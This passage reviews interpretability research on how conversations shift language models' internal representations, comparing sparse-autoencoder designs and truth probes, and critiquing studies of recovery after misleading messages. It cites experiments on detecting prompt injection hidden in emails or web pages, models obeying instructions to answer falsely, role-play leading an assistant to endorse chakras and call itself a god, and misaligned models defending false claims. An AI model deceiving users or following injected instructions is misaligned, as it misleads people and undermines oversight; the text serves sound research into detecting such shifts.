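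Much of the slow features' ability to track a subject comes from averaging over tokens. In one text made of four sentences on four subjects, the researchers compared these features at every pair of tokens. The features' states had a cosine similarity 0.57 higher for tokens on the same subject than for tokens on different subjects. For their activations at single tokens, the gap was only 0.03. Averaging improves ordinary SAE features too. With a running average at $\lambda = 0.9$, all the features of the standard SAE together scored 0.91 on the subject test, higher than the full Persistent SAE's 0.83. However, the averaged features were much worse at rebuilding the residual stream, accounting for 25% to 33% of its variance, compared with 73% for the original SAE. That may not matter to someone who only wants to know what a passage is about.

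The test with the longest contexts used prompt injection, where an AI agent reads a malicious instruction hidden in an email or a web page. The researchers gave Gemma-2-2B transcripts of agents that had encountered such an instruction but not followed it, and of agents that had encountered none. They trained probes on the model's internal states at the end of the untrusted text, then applied the same probes up to 350 tokens later. Fast features and standard SAEs detected the injection best at the end of the untrusted text, but further on their performance dropped towards chance, while the slow states kept a clearer signal.

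Luo and colleagues suggest two sources for this signal: the decaying state, and new activations of the same slow features in the later text. The second probably matters more at 350 tokens. By then, a state with the cosmology feature's half-life has almost completely decayed, and even a $\lambda$ of 0.99 leaves only 3%. Unless many of the relevant features have a $\lambda$ close to the cap of 0.999, the signal must come mostly from the model's later vectors.

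The distinction matters for measuring recovery because a slow state lags behind changes in either direction. Suppose a feature with $\lambda = 0.99$ had a state of 4 at the baseline, and the misleading message lowered it to 1. The correction immediately returns the activations to 4. A researcher who measures the state 20 tokens later gets $0.82 \times 1 + 0.18 \times 4 = 1.5$, a recovery of 18%, although the model's representation has recovered completely. Researchers can avoid this error by reporting the activation at each token alongside the state, or by resetting the state before the final question.

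### Other assumptions about time

Three other designs also try to separate lasting content from passing detail, and each starts from a different idea of how the two differ.

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2026) builds on the idea that high-level content stays about the same from one token to the next, while grammar and word choice vary. The method reserves 20% of the features for high-level content. An extra training term pushes these features to be similar at neighbouring tokens and different between unrelated texts. In texts made by joining unrelated passages, the most active features switched on and off near the joins, while those of a comparison sparse autoencoder fluctuated from token to token. Probes on the new features were also better at identifying the subject of a question.

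Some features stayed active in later, unrelated passages. Bhalla and colleagues call this leakage and think the model may be retaining past context. Their encoder, unlike a Persistent SAE, takes only one token's vector as input and has no memory, so whatever activates the feature must be in that vector. It could still come from something in the new passage that resembles the old one. Running the model on the new passage alone would distinguish between these explanations.

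The reserved features do not reliably change more slowly than the rest. Bhalla and colleagues measured how sharply features jump between tokens in Pythia-160M, and the reserved features scored 0.09 against 0.17 for the others (lower is smoother). When Luo and colleagues trained their own version on the same model, the reserved features scored higher, at 0.18 against 0.11. They also found no clear difference in empirical persistence between the groups.

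The second design splits each token's vector into a predictable part and a novel part. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) show that standard SAE training treats the features at each token as independent of those at all others, and that this describes language models poorly. In their tests, the vectors of the previous 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in the current one. Because of this, they use an attention module to compute the predictable part with the help of earlier vectors, and a sparse code to describe the novel part. They assume independence over time only for the novel part, and say that even this may be wrong.

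They then separated slow from fast changes in the model's activations and compared both with each code. A score of 1 means the two have the same pattern of similarities between tokens. The predictable part scored 0.75 with the slow changes and 0.18 with the fast ones, while standard SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37 with the slow changes and 0.54 with the fast ones. In stories, the predictable part grouped tokens by event, whereas standard SAEs tended to group them by word, for example putting the occurrences of "and" together. In chat transcripts, the predictable part also separated the user's tokens from the assistant's, although these excerpts were only 350 tokens long and mostly contained a single exchange.

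After a correction, the attention module can draw on the vectors of the misleading message as well as those of the correction. If the old claim shows up in the predictable part, the module may have retrieved it from the misleading message. The predictable part's share also depends on the layer. In a Llama model, this part dominated at about half depth but not at about 81%, perhaps because late layers discard context that they don't need for the next word.

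Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, average the residual stream over a whole turn, meaning one message from the user or the assistant, and train an SAE on these averages. They assume that the high-level properties of a message are spread over many of its tokens, so averaging keeps them and cancels the detail of single words. They reject the idea that features vary smoothly between neighbouring tokens, and point out that features for concepts often activate at scattered positions, which fits the very short runs that Cagnetta and Acevedo found.

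In one example from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), the assistant says that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The strongest features of a per-token sparse autoencoder (SAE) were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest features of the turn-averaged SAE included one for incorrect answers to digit puzzles. In a larger test, a language model read a structured summary of each turn and judged which SAE's list of features described it more completely. It chose the turn-averaged list over the per-token one (ranked by each feature's highest activation) in 79.7% of cases. The per-token list was better for identifying the right turn out of ten, with 95.0% accuracy against 73.9%, because it often contains specific words. The update presents the method among preliminary results that readers should treat like remarks at a lab meeting.

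Der and colleagues also fed turn averages to an ordinary per-token SAE, and its error rose to 0.355, from 0.162 on single tokens. An SAE trained on averages had an error of 0.097. This is another reason to doubt the comparison of concealing and confessing replies, which passed averages through an SAE in the same way.

### A lost topic or a word that has gone by

| Design | Assumption about time | What one reading covers | Can earlier tokens enter through the instrument? |
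|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | Tokens are independent | One token | No |
| Temporal SAE | High-level content is similar at neighbouring tokens | One token | No |
| Persistent SAE | Each feature fades at its own fixed rate | All tokens so far, weighted towards the latest | Yes, through the state |
| Predictable and novel parts | Much of each vector follows from earlier ones | One token, in two parts | Yes, through attention |
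| Turn-averaged SAE | High-level content is spread over the whole turn | One turn | Only from the same turn |

If a feature from a standard SAE was active in the first battery message but is zero at the final question, these two readings cannot show whether the model no longer represents the topic or the feature only responds to a word like "passed".

The Persistent SAE helps most here because it gives each feature a value of $\lambda$ before the test begins. A researcher can therefore decide not to count a fall in a low-$\lambda$ feature as a loss of the topic, and look only at the slow features. Reading several slow features together is safer than relying on one. When Luo and colleagues followed a passage with a new document on either the same subject or a different one, the features that usually occur with a given feature differed more between the two cases than the feature itself did,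 for up to 256 tokens.

The predictable part of Lubana and colleagues' split can serve a similar purpose, but it may bring back old content. Turn-averaged features suit comparisons of whole messages, such as the colleague's remark and the correction. They are less suited to a final question of five or six words, because a single token can still sway an average over so few. Temporal SAEs give a usable reading at a single token, but the reversed result in Pythia-160M is a reason to check first whether the reserved features persist.

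Even a slow feature may depend on vocabulary, because texts on the same subject share many words. A stricter test would compare two continuations of a text. One would stay on the topic but avoid the original words, and the other would repeat those words in a different context, such as "passed" in a sentence about a student's exam. A topic feature should stay active only in the first continuation, and a word feature only in the second.

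But the remark, the correction and the final question in the battery conversation are all about the coating, so features for batteries could stay active throughout while the model's assessment of the evidence changes. Apart from the injection test, the results on slow features mostly concern subjects and events. Features for a judgment such as "this finding has good support" may not stay active as long as features for the subject it is about.

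## Probe experiments on changing conversations

Researchers can compare how a model represents a true answer and a false one to find out whether its assessment of the evidence has changed, rather than just the topic. Lampinen and colleagues did this with a linear probe at successive points in several conversations. In two of them, the probe came to score false answers about the topic higher than true ones. A correction at the end of one conversation partly undid the change.

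### Why the probe's training included opposite day

The researchers' main experiments used Gemma 3 27B and two kinds of yes/no questions. Generic questions cover basic science and the model's identity, such as "Are you a large language model?", so their answers should not depend on the conversation. Topic questions are about the subject of one conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective conscious experiences). A language model drafted the questions and rewrote each one so that the opposite answer was true. The researchers removed ambiguous questions by hand. Since "yes" is the true answer about half the time, a probe can't succeed by scoring one word higher than the other.

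The probe learns only from generic questions. With $\phi$ for its score, and $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ for the true and false answers to question $q_i$, the factuality margin described earlier is

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

The subtraction cancels any shift that affects both answers equally. This matters because one of the conversations lowered the scores of both true and false answers, as well as reversing their order. But because the margin is a sum, it can hide errors on single questions. If the true and false answers score 3 and −2 on one question, and 0.5 and 1 on another, the margin is $5 - 0.5 = 4.5$, even though the probe scores the false answer higher on the second question.

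The first probe was trained on questions with no preceding conversation, and it failed when tested on a short scripted conversation. In the script, the user declares that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The assistant then gives two false answers, including that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun. After the user's instruction, the probe separated true and false answers to new science questions much less clearly. After the assistant's two false answers, it ranked false answers to the new questions above true ones. A similar probe for ethical answers also reversed its ranking.

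The first probe may have tracked the answer the model is expected to give rather than the true answer. These are the same in an ordinary conversation, so the training examples could not separate them. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training set, still labelled by what is true. A probe that tracks the expected answer misclassifies these examples, so training favours a direction that works in both settings. They used this more robust probe for the rest of their main experiments, although the original gave similar results.

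The layer was chosen partly by how well the probe handled generic questions after the conversations under study, so it is less surprising that the generic readings stayed stable. However, the contrast between generic and topic questions appeared at every layer from about a third of the way through the model onward.

### Two conversations that reversed the readings

The first conversation is part of a published exchange with another model about its consciousness. The second is a role-play, written by a language model, in which the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres of the body in some Indian traditions) and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma wrote neither conversation, but the researchers replayed each one as if Gemma had given the assistant's replies, then added a test question and an answer.

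In both conversations, the margin for the topic questions went from positive to negative, while the margin for generic questions changed little. The researchers also measured how often the model itself answered correctly:

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
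| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

Guessing would score 50%, so 0% on the chakras questions means the model consistently gave the answer that fits the role-play. The chakras conversation also affected scores on questions about the model's identity, perhaps because the assistant had claimed to be a god.

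The consciousness questions are weaker evidence about truth because their scoring treats "no" as the factual answer to whether the model has experiences, and that answer is disputed. Lampinen and colleagues included the more dramatic role-play about chakras so that the right answers would be less ambiguous.

They also tried contrast-consistent search, which looks, without labels, for a direction that gives consistent results for "yes" and "no". With no conversation, 70 of 100 runs classified at least 90% of the generic questions correctly. After a long conversation, many of these directions did worse than chance on the topic questions, and often on the generic ones too. The reversal therefore does not depend on labelled training examples, though the labelled probe was more stable.

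### Arguments, stories and other models

A script written by someone else might affect a model differently from a conversation it took part in. To check this, the researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies, changing the user's messages only where the new replies made it necessary. The probe readings reversed in much the same way as they had with the script.

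In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the readings on the consciousness questions swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. By then the context contained claims from both sides, so the amount of false content cannot explain the swings.

Two stories that the assistant wrote at the user's request changed the readings far less than the conversations did. One about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed them, and one about a conscious language model with the same name as the tested model changed them somewhat more. It seems to matter whether the assistant makes a claim in its own voice or as part of an explicit fiction. But with only two stories, other differences between them and the conversations could also explain the result.

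In the battery conversation, the colleague's remark might therefore do less damage than a reply in which the model agrees with it. The experiments do not test this directly, because the assistant itself took up the role or made the claims in all the long conversations.

Gemma 3 12B showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4B model showed little reliable change. This could be an effect of size, or the smaller model may be worse at using a long context. Qwen3 14B also showed the opposite-day reversals for both facts and ethics, though with more noise. Even without a conversation, it answered only 75% to 86% of the generic questions correctly. It had no reliable baseline on the consciousness questions, so the evidence from a second model family covers only opposite day.

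### One correction at the end

To test the effect of a correction, Lampinen and colleagues added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation. The user says the assistant has been undergoing evaluation and asks it to review the whole conversation and report any problems with its responses. The assistant replies that it had been reinforcing misleading ideas and cites examples.

After this exchange, the margin for the chakras questions moved substantially back towards the true answers, but did not rise above zero, the level expected by chance. That limits how large the recovery can have been. With a positive baseline $b$, a negative contaminated margin $c$ and a final margin of at most zero,

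$$\text{recovery} = \frac{a-c}{b-c} \le \frac{|c|}{b+|c|}$$

For example, if the conversation had lowered the margin from 4 to −2, recovery could be at most $2/6$, or 33%. Recovery could exceed 50% only if the conversation had pushed the margin further below zero than it had started above zero.

The exchange also lowered the margin for generic questions, which the researchers did not expect. The model still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly. The researchers suggest that playing a critic of its own behaviour may make the model less confident in later answers. If the exchange weakened the probe's readings in general, the topic margin would understate how much of the topic-specific change the exchange had reversed. The experiment had no matched control with a neutral exchange, which would help to separate these effects.

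The correction is also unusually strong. It combines a request to review everything with a reply disowning the assistant's earlier claims, so the experiment can't show which part mattered. A user who corrects one fact and moves on, as in the battery conversation, gives the model a much weaker cue to change roles. The researchers report accuracy after the exchange only for generic questions, so it is unclear whether the model's answers about chakras recovered more or less than the probe's readings.

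This result comes from one wording at the end of one conversation, tested on one model. It is good evidence that a later message can quickly reverse part of such a shift, but it gives little information about how much a typical correction reverses or whether a few more exchanges would have reversed the rest.

### A steering direction that reversed once

If a conversation changes the reading along a direction, it might also change the effect of intervening on that direction. Lampinen and colleagues tested this by steering the model's answers. They fitted a new direction at the token just before the answer, to separate questions whose correct answer is "yes" from those whose correct answer is "no". They needed a new direction because the readings described so far come from a token where the answer has already been given.

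With no conversation before the question, steering along this direction made the model more likely to say "yes" to both the chakras and the consciousness questions. After the chakras conversation, the same intervention made it more likely to say "no". After the consciousness conversation, steering had roughly the same effect as with no conversation, even though the factuality margin had also reversed. So a reversed margin at the answer token does not reliably predict a reversed steering effect at the token before it.

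### A role, a belief or a probe that no longer measures truth

Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation, meaning that the model's representations adapt to the character it is currently playing. This fits the results from the argument between two copies, the weak effect of stories and the quick shift after the self-critique. If the conversation had changed something more lasting, such as a belief, the probe readings probably wouldn't change with each speaker.

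However, role-play does not always move a truth probe this far. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical people and tested claims those people would have accepted but that are now known to be false, such as light travelling through an invisible aether. With a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation), Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character in every test. Claims the character would have accepted scored somewhat higher than other false claims on the same topics, but still well short of the range for true statements. Up to 32 question-and-answer pairs about the character's life had a similar but weaker effect.

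Sturgeon and colleagues applied their probe to each claim in a user message, whereas Lampinen and colleagues applied theirs to the assistant's answer. This probably isn't the main reason their results differed, because Sturgeon and colleagues' results barely changed when they moved the claims into the assistant's turn. A more likely reason is that in the chakras script, the assistant keeps making claims about the subject of the test questions before the test, whereas a system prompt names a character and the biographical answers describe a life. The models and the probes' training data also differed, so this remains a guess.

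Sturgeon and colleagues also show what stronger evidence of a changed belief would look like. They fine-tuned models on harmful advice, which makes them misaligned on many other subjects. In Llama 3.3 70B, this raised the probe score of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28, on a scale where 0 is the model's average for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. Fine-tuning on a historical character raised the score of that character's false claims by only 0.05. When challenged, the misaligned model defended 56% of its false claims, compared with 14% for the models trained on a character. Asking Gemma to defend its claims about chakras, or to reason from them on a new problem, would similarly test what the conversation changed.

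Third, the probe may no longer measure truth after the conversation. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this problem in a simple game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the expected answer are always the same with an ally and always opposite with a rival, so a probe trained only on ally cases could be tracking either.

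In a Gemma 2 9B model trained to play this game, the probe trained on allies scored 0.006 on rivals, where 1 means it ranks every pair of trials correctly and 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit was still easy to read even though the first probe ranked nearly every pair backwards. However, the second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have only read a copy of the bit from the prompt. The prompt contains no such copy when the truth depends on what the model learned in training.

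Adding opposite-day examples removes this ambiguity, but other properties can correlate with truth in the training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested several such properties. In one test, the instructions require an answer in square brackets, and the probe scores a true answer in round brackets and a false one in square brackets. In Llama 3.3 70B, nearly all the earlier probes gave the correctly formatted false answer the higher truth score.

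They also followed each prompt to play a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or an astrologer, with both true and false answers. In Gemma 3 27B, a probe trained on plain true and false statements scored 0.668 on these answers. Adding questions where the model had been told to give the wrong answer raised this to 0.900. The lowest score for any character was 0.693, for a British wizard. So training similar to opposite day helps a great deal, including in the model that Lampinen and colleagues used, but the test used only single-turn prompts. This kind of training did not prevent a reversal in the chakras conversation.

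Opposite-day training may not stop a probe from following whatever answer the model has settled on. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a trivia question was correct, then applied the same probe after the user's next message. When Qwen2.5-7B kept a wrong answer after being asked again, the probe's score (from 0 to 1) rose by 0.32 on average for questions outside the probe's training set. On the probe's training questions, the score also rose when the model switched to a correct answer that the user had supplied. The evidence for this pattern was weaker in Llama-3-8B, and four other models did not show it reliably on new questions. If an assistant has defended claims about chakras for several turns, a probe's score might rise similarly for answers that fit those claims.

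The chakras questions cannot separate these explanations well. By the end of the conversation, the model's answer was wrong on every question, so "false" and "what this character would say" were the same label. A better set would include questions on the topic that the character answers correctly. On those questions, a probe that followed the role would score the true answer higher, while a probe that had reversed would score the false answer higher.

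### Whether the role follows the latest message

If the readings depend on the model's current role, a correction can work only as fast as the role can change. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how close a model is to its usual assistant character in *The Assistant Axis*. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the models' internal vectors over the replies. The axis runs from the average for all the roles to the average for the default assistant, and projecting a reply onto it gives the model's position.

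In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. Lu and colleagues then used a numerical summary of each user message's meaning to predict the position of the model's next reply. The summary explained 53% to 77% of the variation in that position, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. They conclude that the position depends mainly on the latest message, and much less on where the model was before.

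The percentages are less clear evidence for this than they appear, though it would be encouraging for corrections if true. A message about a panic attack is also a sign that the conversation is probably therapy-like, so it carries information about the earlier messages too. If only the latest message mattered and successive messages were unrelated, the latest message would explain about half as much of the change in position as of the position itself, or roughly 27% to 39%, because the other half of the change would come from the message before it. The observed 10% is much lower, as one would expect if messages in the same conversation resemble each other. To isolate the effect of history, researchers would have to give a model the same final message after different conversations.

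Another of their experiments suggests that an earlier role can affect a model's later replies. They gave models a role and an unrelated question, then made a harmful request in the next turn. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second reply was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But the instruction to play the role was still in the context, so this doesn't show that the earlier position itself had a lasting effect.

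The kind of correction may also matter. Requests for practical help kept models near the assistant end, while pressing them to reflect on how they work moved them away. Asking an assistant to review its own behaviour, as in the chakras test, partly resembles both. A plain factual question or a bounded task might return the model more fully to its usual role, though nobody has tested this on the chakras conversation.

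### Words on a grid

Context can also change how a model represents ordinary words. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) arranged 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "milk", on a four-by-four grid. They generated a long sequence by moving from each word to a random neighbour, and gave it to Llama-3.1-8B. At several points in the sequence, they averaged the model's vectors for each word over its recent occurrences. After about 1,400 words, a plot of these averages along their two main directions of variation showed a recognisable grid.

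To measure the change, they used an energy that is low when neighbouring words have similar vectors:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at predicting a valid next word. Park and colleagues took this as evidence that the model first reorganises its representations and then uses the new structure to solve the task.

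They also arranged the days of the week, which already have an order, in a new circle. The usual weekly order still dominated the two main directions of variation in the model's representations. The new order appeared in the third and fourth directions, and with enough context the model's predictions followed it. A new structure from the context can therefore exist alongside the old one, and a probe that reads only one direction could miss either.

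Another researcher reproduced the grid but proposed a simpler explanation based on two known types of attention head. Previous-token heads copy information from each word to the next. Induction heads find earlier occurrences of the current word and retrieve what followed them. Consecutive words in the sequence are always neighbours on the grid, so the model can predict a valid next word by recalling pairs that have already appeared, without a map of the grid.

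Switching off the strongest induction heads made the predictions much worse but left the grid visible, so the grid alone is not enough for good predictions. Switching off the strongest previous-token heads disrupted both the predictions and the grid. In a small simulation, the researcher gave each word a random vector and mixed in its neighbours' vectors once, which was enough to produce a grid. The simulation is far simpler than a real model, and it does not explain why the grid appears only after a long sequence. Still, the simulation and the interventions together are good evidence that much of the visible grid is a by-product of mixing the vectors of adjacent words.

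This objection applies less to the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found. They compared readings at the same answer token after the same question, with and without the conversation, so the words just before that token were identical. Copying from those words can't by itself have reversed the readings, but attention to the assistant's earlier claims could have. Researchers could test whether the model retrieves those claims directly by blocking attention to them at the final question while keeping the rest of the conversation.

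## SAE features under misleading instructions and messages

A truth probe measures one labelled concept, so it can't show what else a conversation changed. SAE features cover much more of a model's representation. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) used them to study what changes when a prompt asks for false answers. Their experiments include no correction, so they cannot test recovery. An independent researcher tested it in April 2026 on Google's Gemma 3 models and concluded that the affected features never recover after one-sided comments. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion, mainly because the researcher chose features whose activation had already fallen and published inconsistent figures.

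### An instruction to answer falsely

Long and colleagues asked models to judge statements, such as that Tokyo is in Japan, by answering with one word, "True" or "False". They told the model either that it was honest and should assess the statement correctly (the truthful prompt) or that it was dishonest and should assess it incorrectly (the deceptive prompt). A neutral prompt included neither instruction. Some statements followed templates on six topics, including cities and inventors, and others were more varied claims about the world.

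The deceptive prompt worked much better on some models than on others. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Simple statements, truthful prompt | Simple statements, deceptive prompt | Varied claims, truthful prompt | Varied claims, deceptive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.1% | 10.3% | 77.0% | 29.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97.9% | 15.9% | 78.6% | 43.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.6% | 59.8% | 78.2% | 55.0% |
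| Mistral-7B | 96.1% | 92.2% | 77.3% | 63.2% |

Long and colleagues write that all the models readily follow deceptive instructions, but Mistral-7B hardly did so on simple statements. They examined the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which obeyed more often. Even these two models answered correctly on many of the varied claims under the deceptive prompt, so the internal readings for those claims mix lies with correct answers.

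They trained linear probes on the residual stream at the last token before the answer to predict which answer the prompt called for. Accuracy was high under all three prompts and peaked around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. They infer that the model keeps the facts and that later layers switch the answer. The probes are weak evidence for this, though it may be right. Each prompt had its own probe, so, as in Jayabahu's game, a probe could be accurate by detecting either the truth or the planned answer. Training a probe on the truthful prompt and applying it to the deceptive one would help distinguish the two.

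### Three measures of the shift

For the SAE comparison, Long and colleagues averaged each feature's activation over a whole dataset, separately for each prompt. They then compared the two lists of averages, $\bar f_T$ for the truthful prompt and $\bar f_D$ for the deceptive one, in three ways:

$$\text{distance} = \lVert \bar f_D - \bar f_T \rVert \qquad \text{cosine} = \frac{\bar f_D \cdot \bar f_T}{\lVert \bar f_D \rVert \, \lVert \bar f_T \rVert} \qquad \text{overlap} = \frac{|A_D \cap A_T|}{|A_D \cup A_T|}$$

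$A_T$ and $A_D$ are the sets of features active under the truthful and deceptive prompts, where a feature counts as active if its average exceeds one millionth. If three features average (2, 1, 0) under the truthful prompt and (0, 1, 2) under the deceptive one, the distance is 2.8, the cosine is 0.2 and the overlap is one third. The overlap gives a lot of weight to rare features, because a single ordinary activation among thousands of statements is enough to make a feature count as active.

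The truthful and neutral prompts gave similar results in Llama, with a cosine above 0.95 and an overlap above 0.80 at every layer. The cosine and overlap between the truthful and deceptive prompts fell sharply from layer 10 to layer 16. The distance peaked at layer 16 in Llama and at layer 21 in Gemma. The pattern in Llama was the same for simple statements about cities and for varied claims. This is good evidence that a deceptive instruction changes many features, and that adding a few words about honesty does not fully explain the change.

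It is much weaker evidence that the model's representation of truth flips, because each average covers true and false statements together. Suppose a feature activates at 4 on true statements and 0 on false ones, and the deceptive prompt reverses this. If half the statements are true, the feature averages 2 under both prompts, and none of the three measures detects the reversal. They do detect a feature that is active whenever the prompt mentions dishonesty, regardless of the statement.

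The most sensitive features look more like this second kind. Long and colleagues picked the two features with the largest change at each layer and found their activations nearly all-or-nothing. One at layer 16 was active almost only under the truthful prompt, and one at layer 32 mostly under the deceptive prompt. Each layer has its own dictionary, so these are two different features, although the paper describes the pattern as a flip. The separation between prompts is too clean to be explained just by picking the features that changed most. But the features could be responding to the word "dishonest", to the role or to the task of giving a reversed answer. A prompt that calls the model dishonest but asks for correct answers would help separate these possibilities.

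For Llama, the SAEs were trained on the base model but the experiments used the instruction-tuned one, which could matter. Chopra (2026) found that after fine-tuning, a model's activation vectors stayed very similar, but the features that a base-model SAE extracted from them diverged significantly. The mismatch probably doesn't explain Long and colleagues' results, because they compared prompts within the same model and also found the shift in Gemma, where their SAEs were made for the instruction-tuned version.

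### Context that contradicts learned facts

A few months earlier, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues had studied features in models that read a false passage (*Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, 2025). One example passage credits the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton with a Taylor Swift song. A model asked who wrote the song may follow the passage or rely on what it learned in training. Linear probes could detect that a passage contradicted the learned answer, most reliably in the middle layers.

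Zhao and colleagues then looked for features whose activations carried the most information about which source the model would follow. Strengthening the features linked to learned knowledge and weakening those linked to the passage raised the share of answers that matched learned knowledge from 26.6% to 47.5% in Llama-3-8B and from 26.3% to 44.1% in Gemma-2-9B. The passage was never corrected, so this does not test recovery either. But the intervention links the chosen features to behaviour, which a difference in activation alone cannot do.

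They also found that replacing the model's vector with the SAE's reconstruction reduced accuracy to nearly zero, because the reconstruction leaves out information. They therefore kept the original vector and added or subtracted only the selected directions.

### Five questions after one-sided comments

The direct tests of recovery come from bigsnarfdude (2026), a pseudonymous independent researcher. The model reads notes that several AI agents share about a mathematical problem, including verified results for three solutions, all with the same tiny remaining error. Colleagues then comment. In the neutral version, they recommend exploring all the solutions. In the one-sided version, up to five comments steer attention away from one solution by mentioning a weakness that can occur in problems of this kind but that the verified results rule out here. The model then gets five questions, which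 mostly become more direct, about what to explore and whether the criticism holds.

The experiments used the 4B, 12B and 27B Gemma 3 models with the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs that McDougall and colleagues trained, in versions with about 16,000 features. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the set covers every layer and has versions fine-tuned for the instruction-tuned models, which avoids the mismatch in the Llama experiments.

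bigsnarfdude (2026), in *Split Personality*, gives the rule for choosing features. "Task features" are those with high activation after neutral comments that fell the most after one-sided ones. "Awareness features" are those with high activation after one-sided comments that rose the most compared with neutral ones. The researcher chose them separately for each model. The task features fell by 56% in the 4B model, 64% in the 12B model and 86.3% in the 27B model. In the base version of the 27B model, they fell by 91.9%.

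The table shows how far the task features came back at each question:

| Question | 4B | 27B | 27B base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What to prioritise | 44% | 1.5% | 5.7% |
| 2. Whether to consider both the favoured and the neglected solution | 10% | 2.5% | 52.3% |
| 3. What the model can tell about the neglected solution | 29% | 30.4% | 32.1% |
| 4. A challenge to its neglect | 1% | 1.9% | 6.7% |
| 5. A statement that the colleague's claim lacks support | 5% | 2.7% | 29.6% |

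The fourth question differed between the two models, so these results are not directly comparable. The 4B model was asked why it would not explore the solution equally, while the 27B model was told that the data contradict the claim.

In its answers to questions 2 to 5, the 4B model named the neglected solution and agreed that the colleague was wrong. The instruction-tuned 27B model named the solution even when it had seen only the one-sided comments. Because the selected features' activations stayed low, bigsnarfdude concludes that the models produce the right words from "surface patterns" without recovering their understanding of the solution.

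"Never" is too strong even on these figures, since the base model reached 52.3% at the second question. About 30% also returned in every column at the third question. That question asks the model to discuss the neglected solution, so the features may only be responding to the current subject.

The readings also matched the answers poorly. In the 4B model, the selected features were highest at the first question, the only one where the answer left out the neglected solution. The later answers named it, but this is weak evidence of understanding because the later questions had already brought it up. A low reading is also weak evidence against understanding, since Prakash and colleagues showed that a model can leave information at earlier tokens and retrieve it shortly before answering.

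### Which percentage the figures report

The post about the 4B model describes its figures as shares of baseline activation, which would make them measures of retention. *Split Personality* calls the 27B figures "mean recovery" but gives no formula. Nearly every number means something different depending on whether it measures retention or recovery.

If the task features in the 4B model fell by 56%, they were at 44% of the baseline before the first question. A retention of 44% at that question would mean they hadn't changed. The 1% at the fourth question would be far below the level left by the one-sided comments, with a recovery of $(0.01 - 0.44)/0.56$, or −77%. In the instruction-tuned 27B model, a fall of 86.3% leaves 13.7% of the baseline. If the figures are retention, four of the five questions pushed the features below that level.

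The features may be less active in answers to pointed questions, which differ in many ways from a discussion of where to look next. This explanation is simpler than supposing that a challenge to the one-sided comments weakened the representation of the neglected solution more than the comments themselves did, which would be strange. The arithmetic could also be wrong if the falls and the later readings came from different runs or sets of features. If the figures instead measure the share of lost activity that was regained, this problem disappears, and 30.4% at the third question means that the features returned to about 40% of the baseline ($0.137 + 0.304 \times 0.863$).

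The write-ups describe no matched control run in which the same five questions followed neutral comments. If the third question gave 32% in such a run, a retention of 30.4% in the 27B model would mean the one-sided comments had almost no lasting effect.

The post also counts active features at layer 22 of the 4B model. The count fell from 138 to 116 after one one-sided comment, which bigsnarfdude describes as 22 features going dark. However, the post lists features that became active in the one-sided conversation, and if any of them switched on at that comment, more than 22 must have switched off. In the neutral conversation, the count rose to 162, so it also changes without any misleading message. Bigsnarfdude acknowledges that raw counts are noisy and recommends following particular features over time, but this depends on choosing the right features.

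### Features chosen because they fell

Picking features because they fell guarantees a fall, and in a large dictionary chance alone can produce a convincing pattern.

A simulated dictionary of 16,000 features shows how. Each feature is active in a random 5% of readings, with an activation of 10, and the comments and questions have no effect on it. The 5% rate is close to what Cagnetta and Acevedo found for frequently active features in real SAEs. A researcher takes one reading after neutral comments and another after one-sided comments. On average, $16{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 760$ features are active in the first reading but not the second, and another 760 are active only in the second. The researcher keeps a few from each group and reads them again at a later question.

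| Features | After neutral comments | After one-sided comments | Average at a later question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen because they fell | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Chosen because they rose | 0 | 10 | 0.5 |
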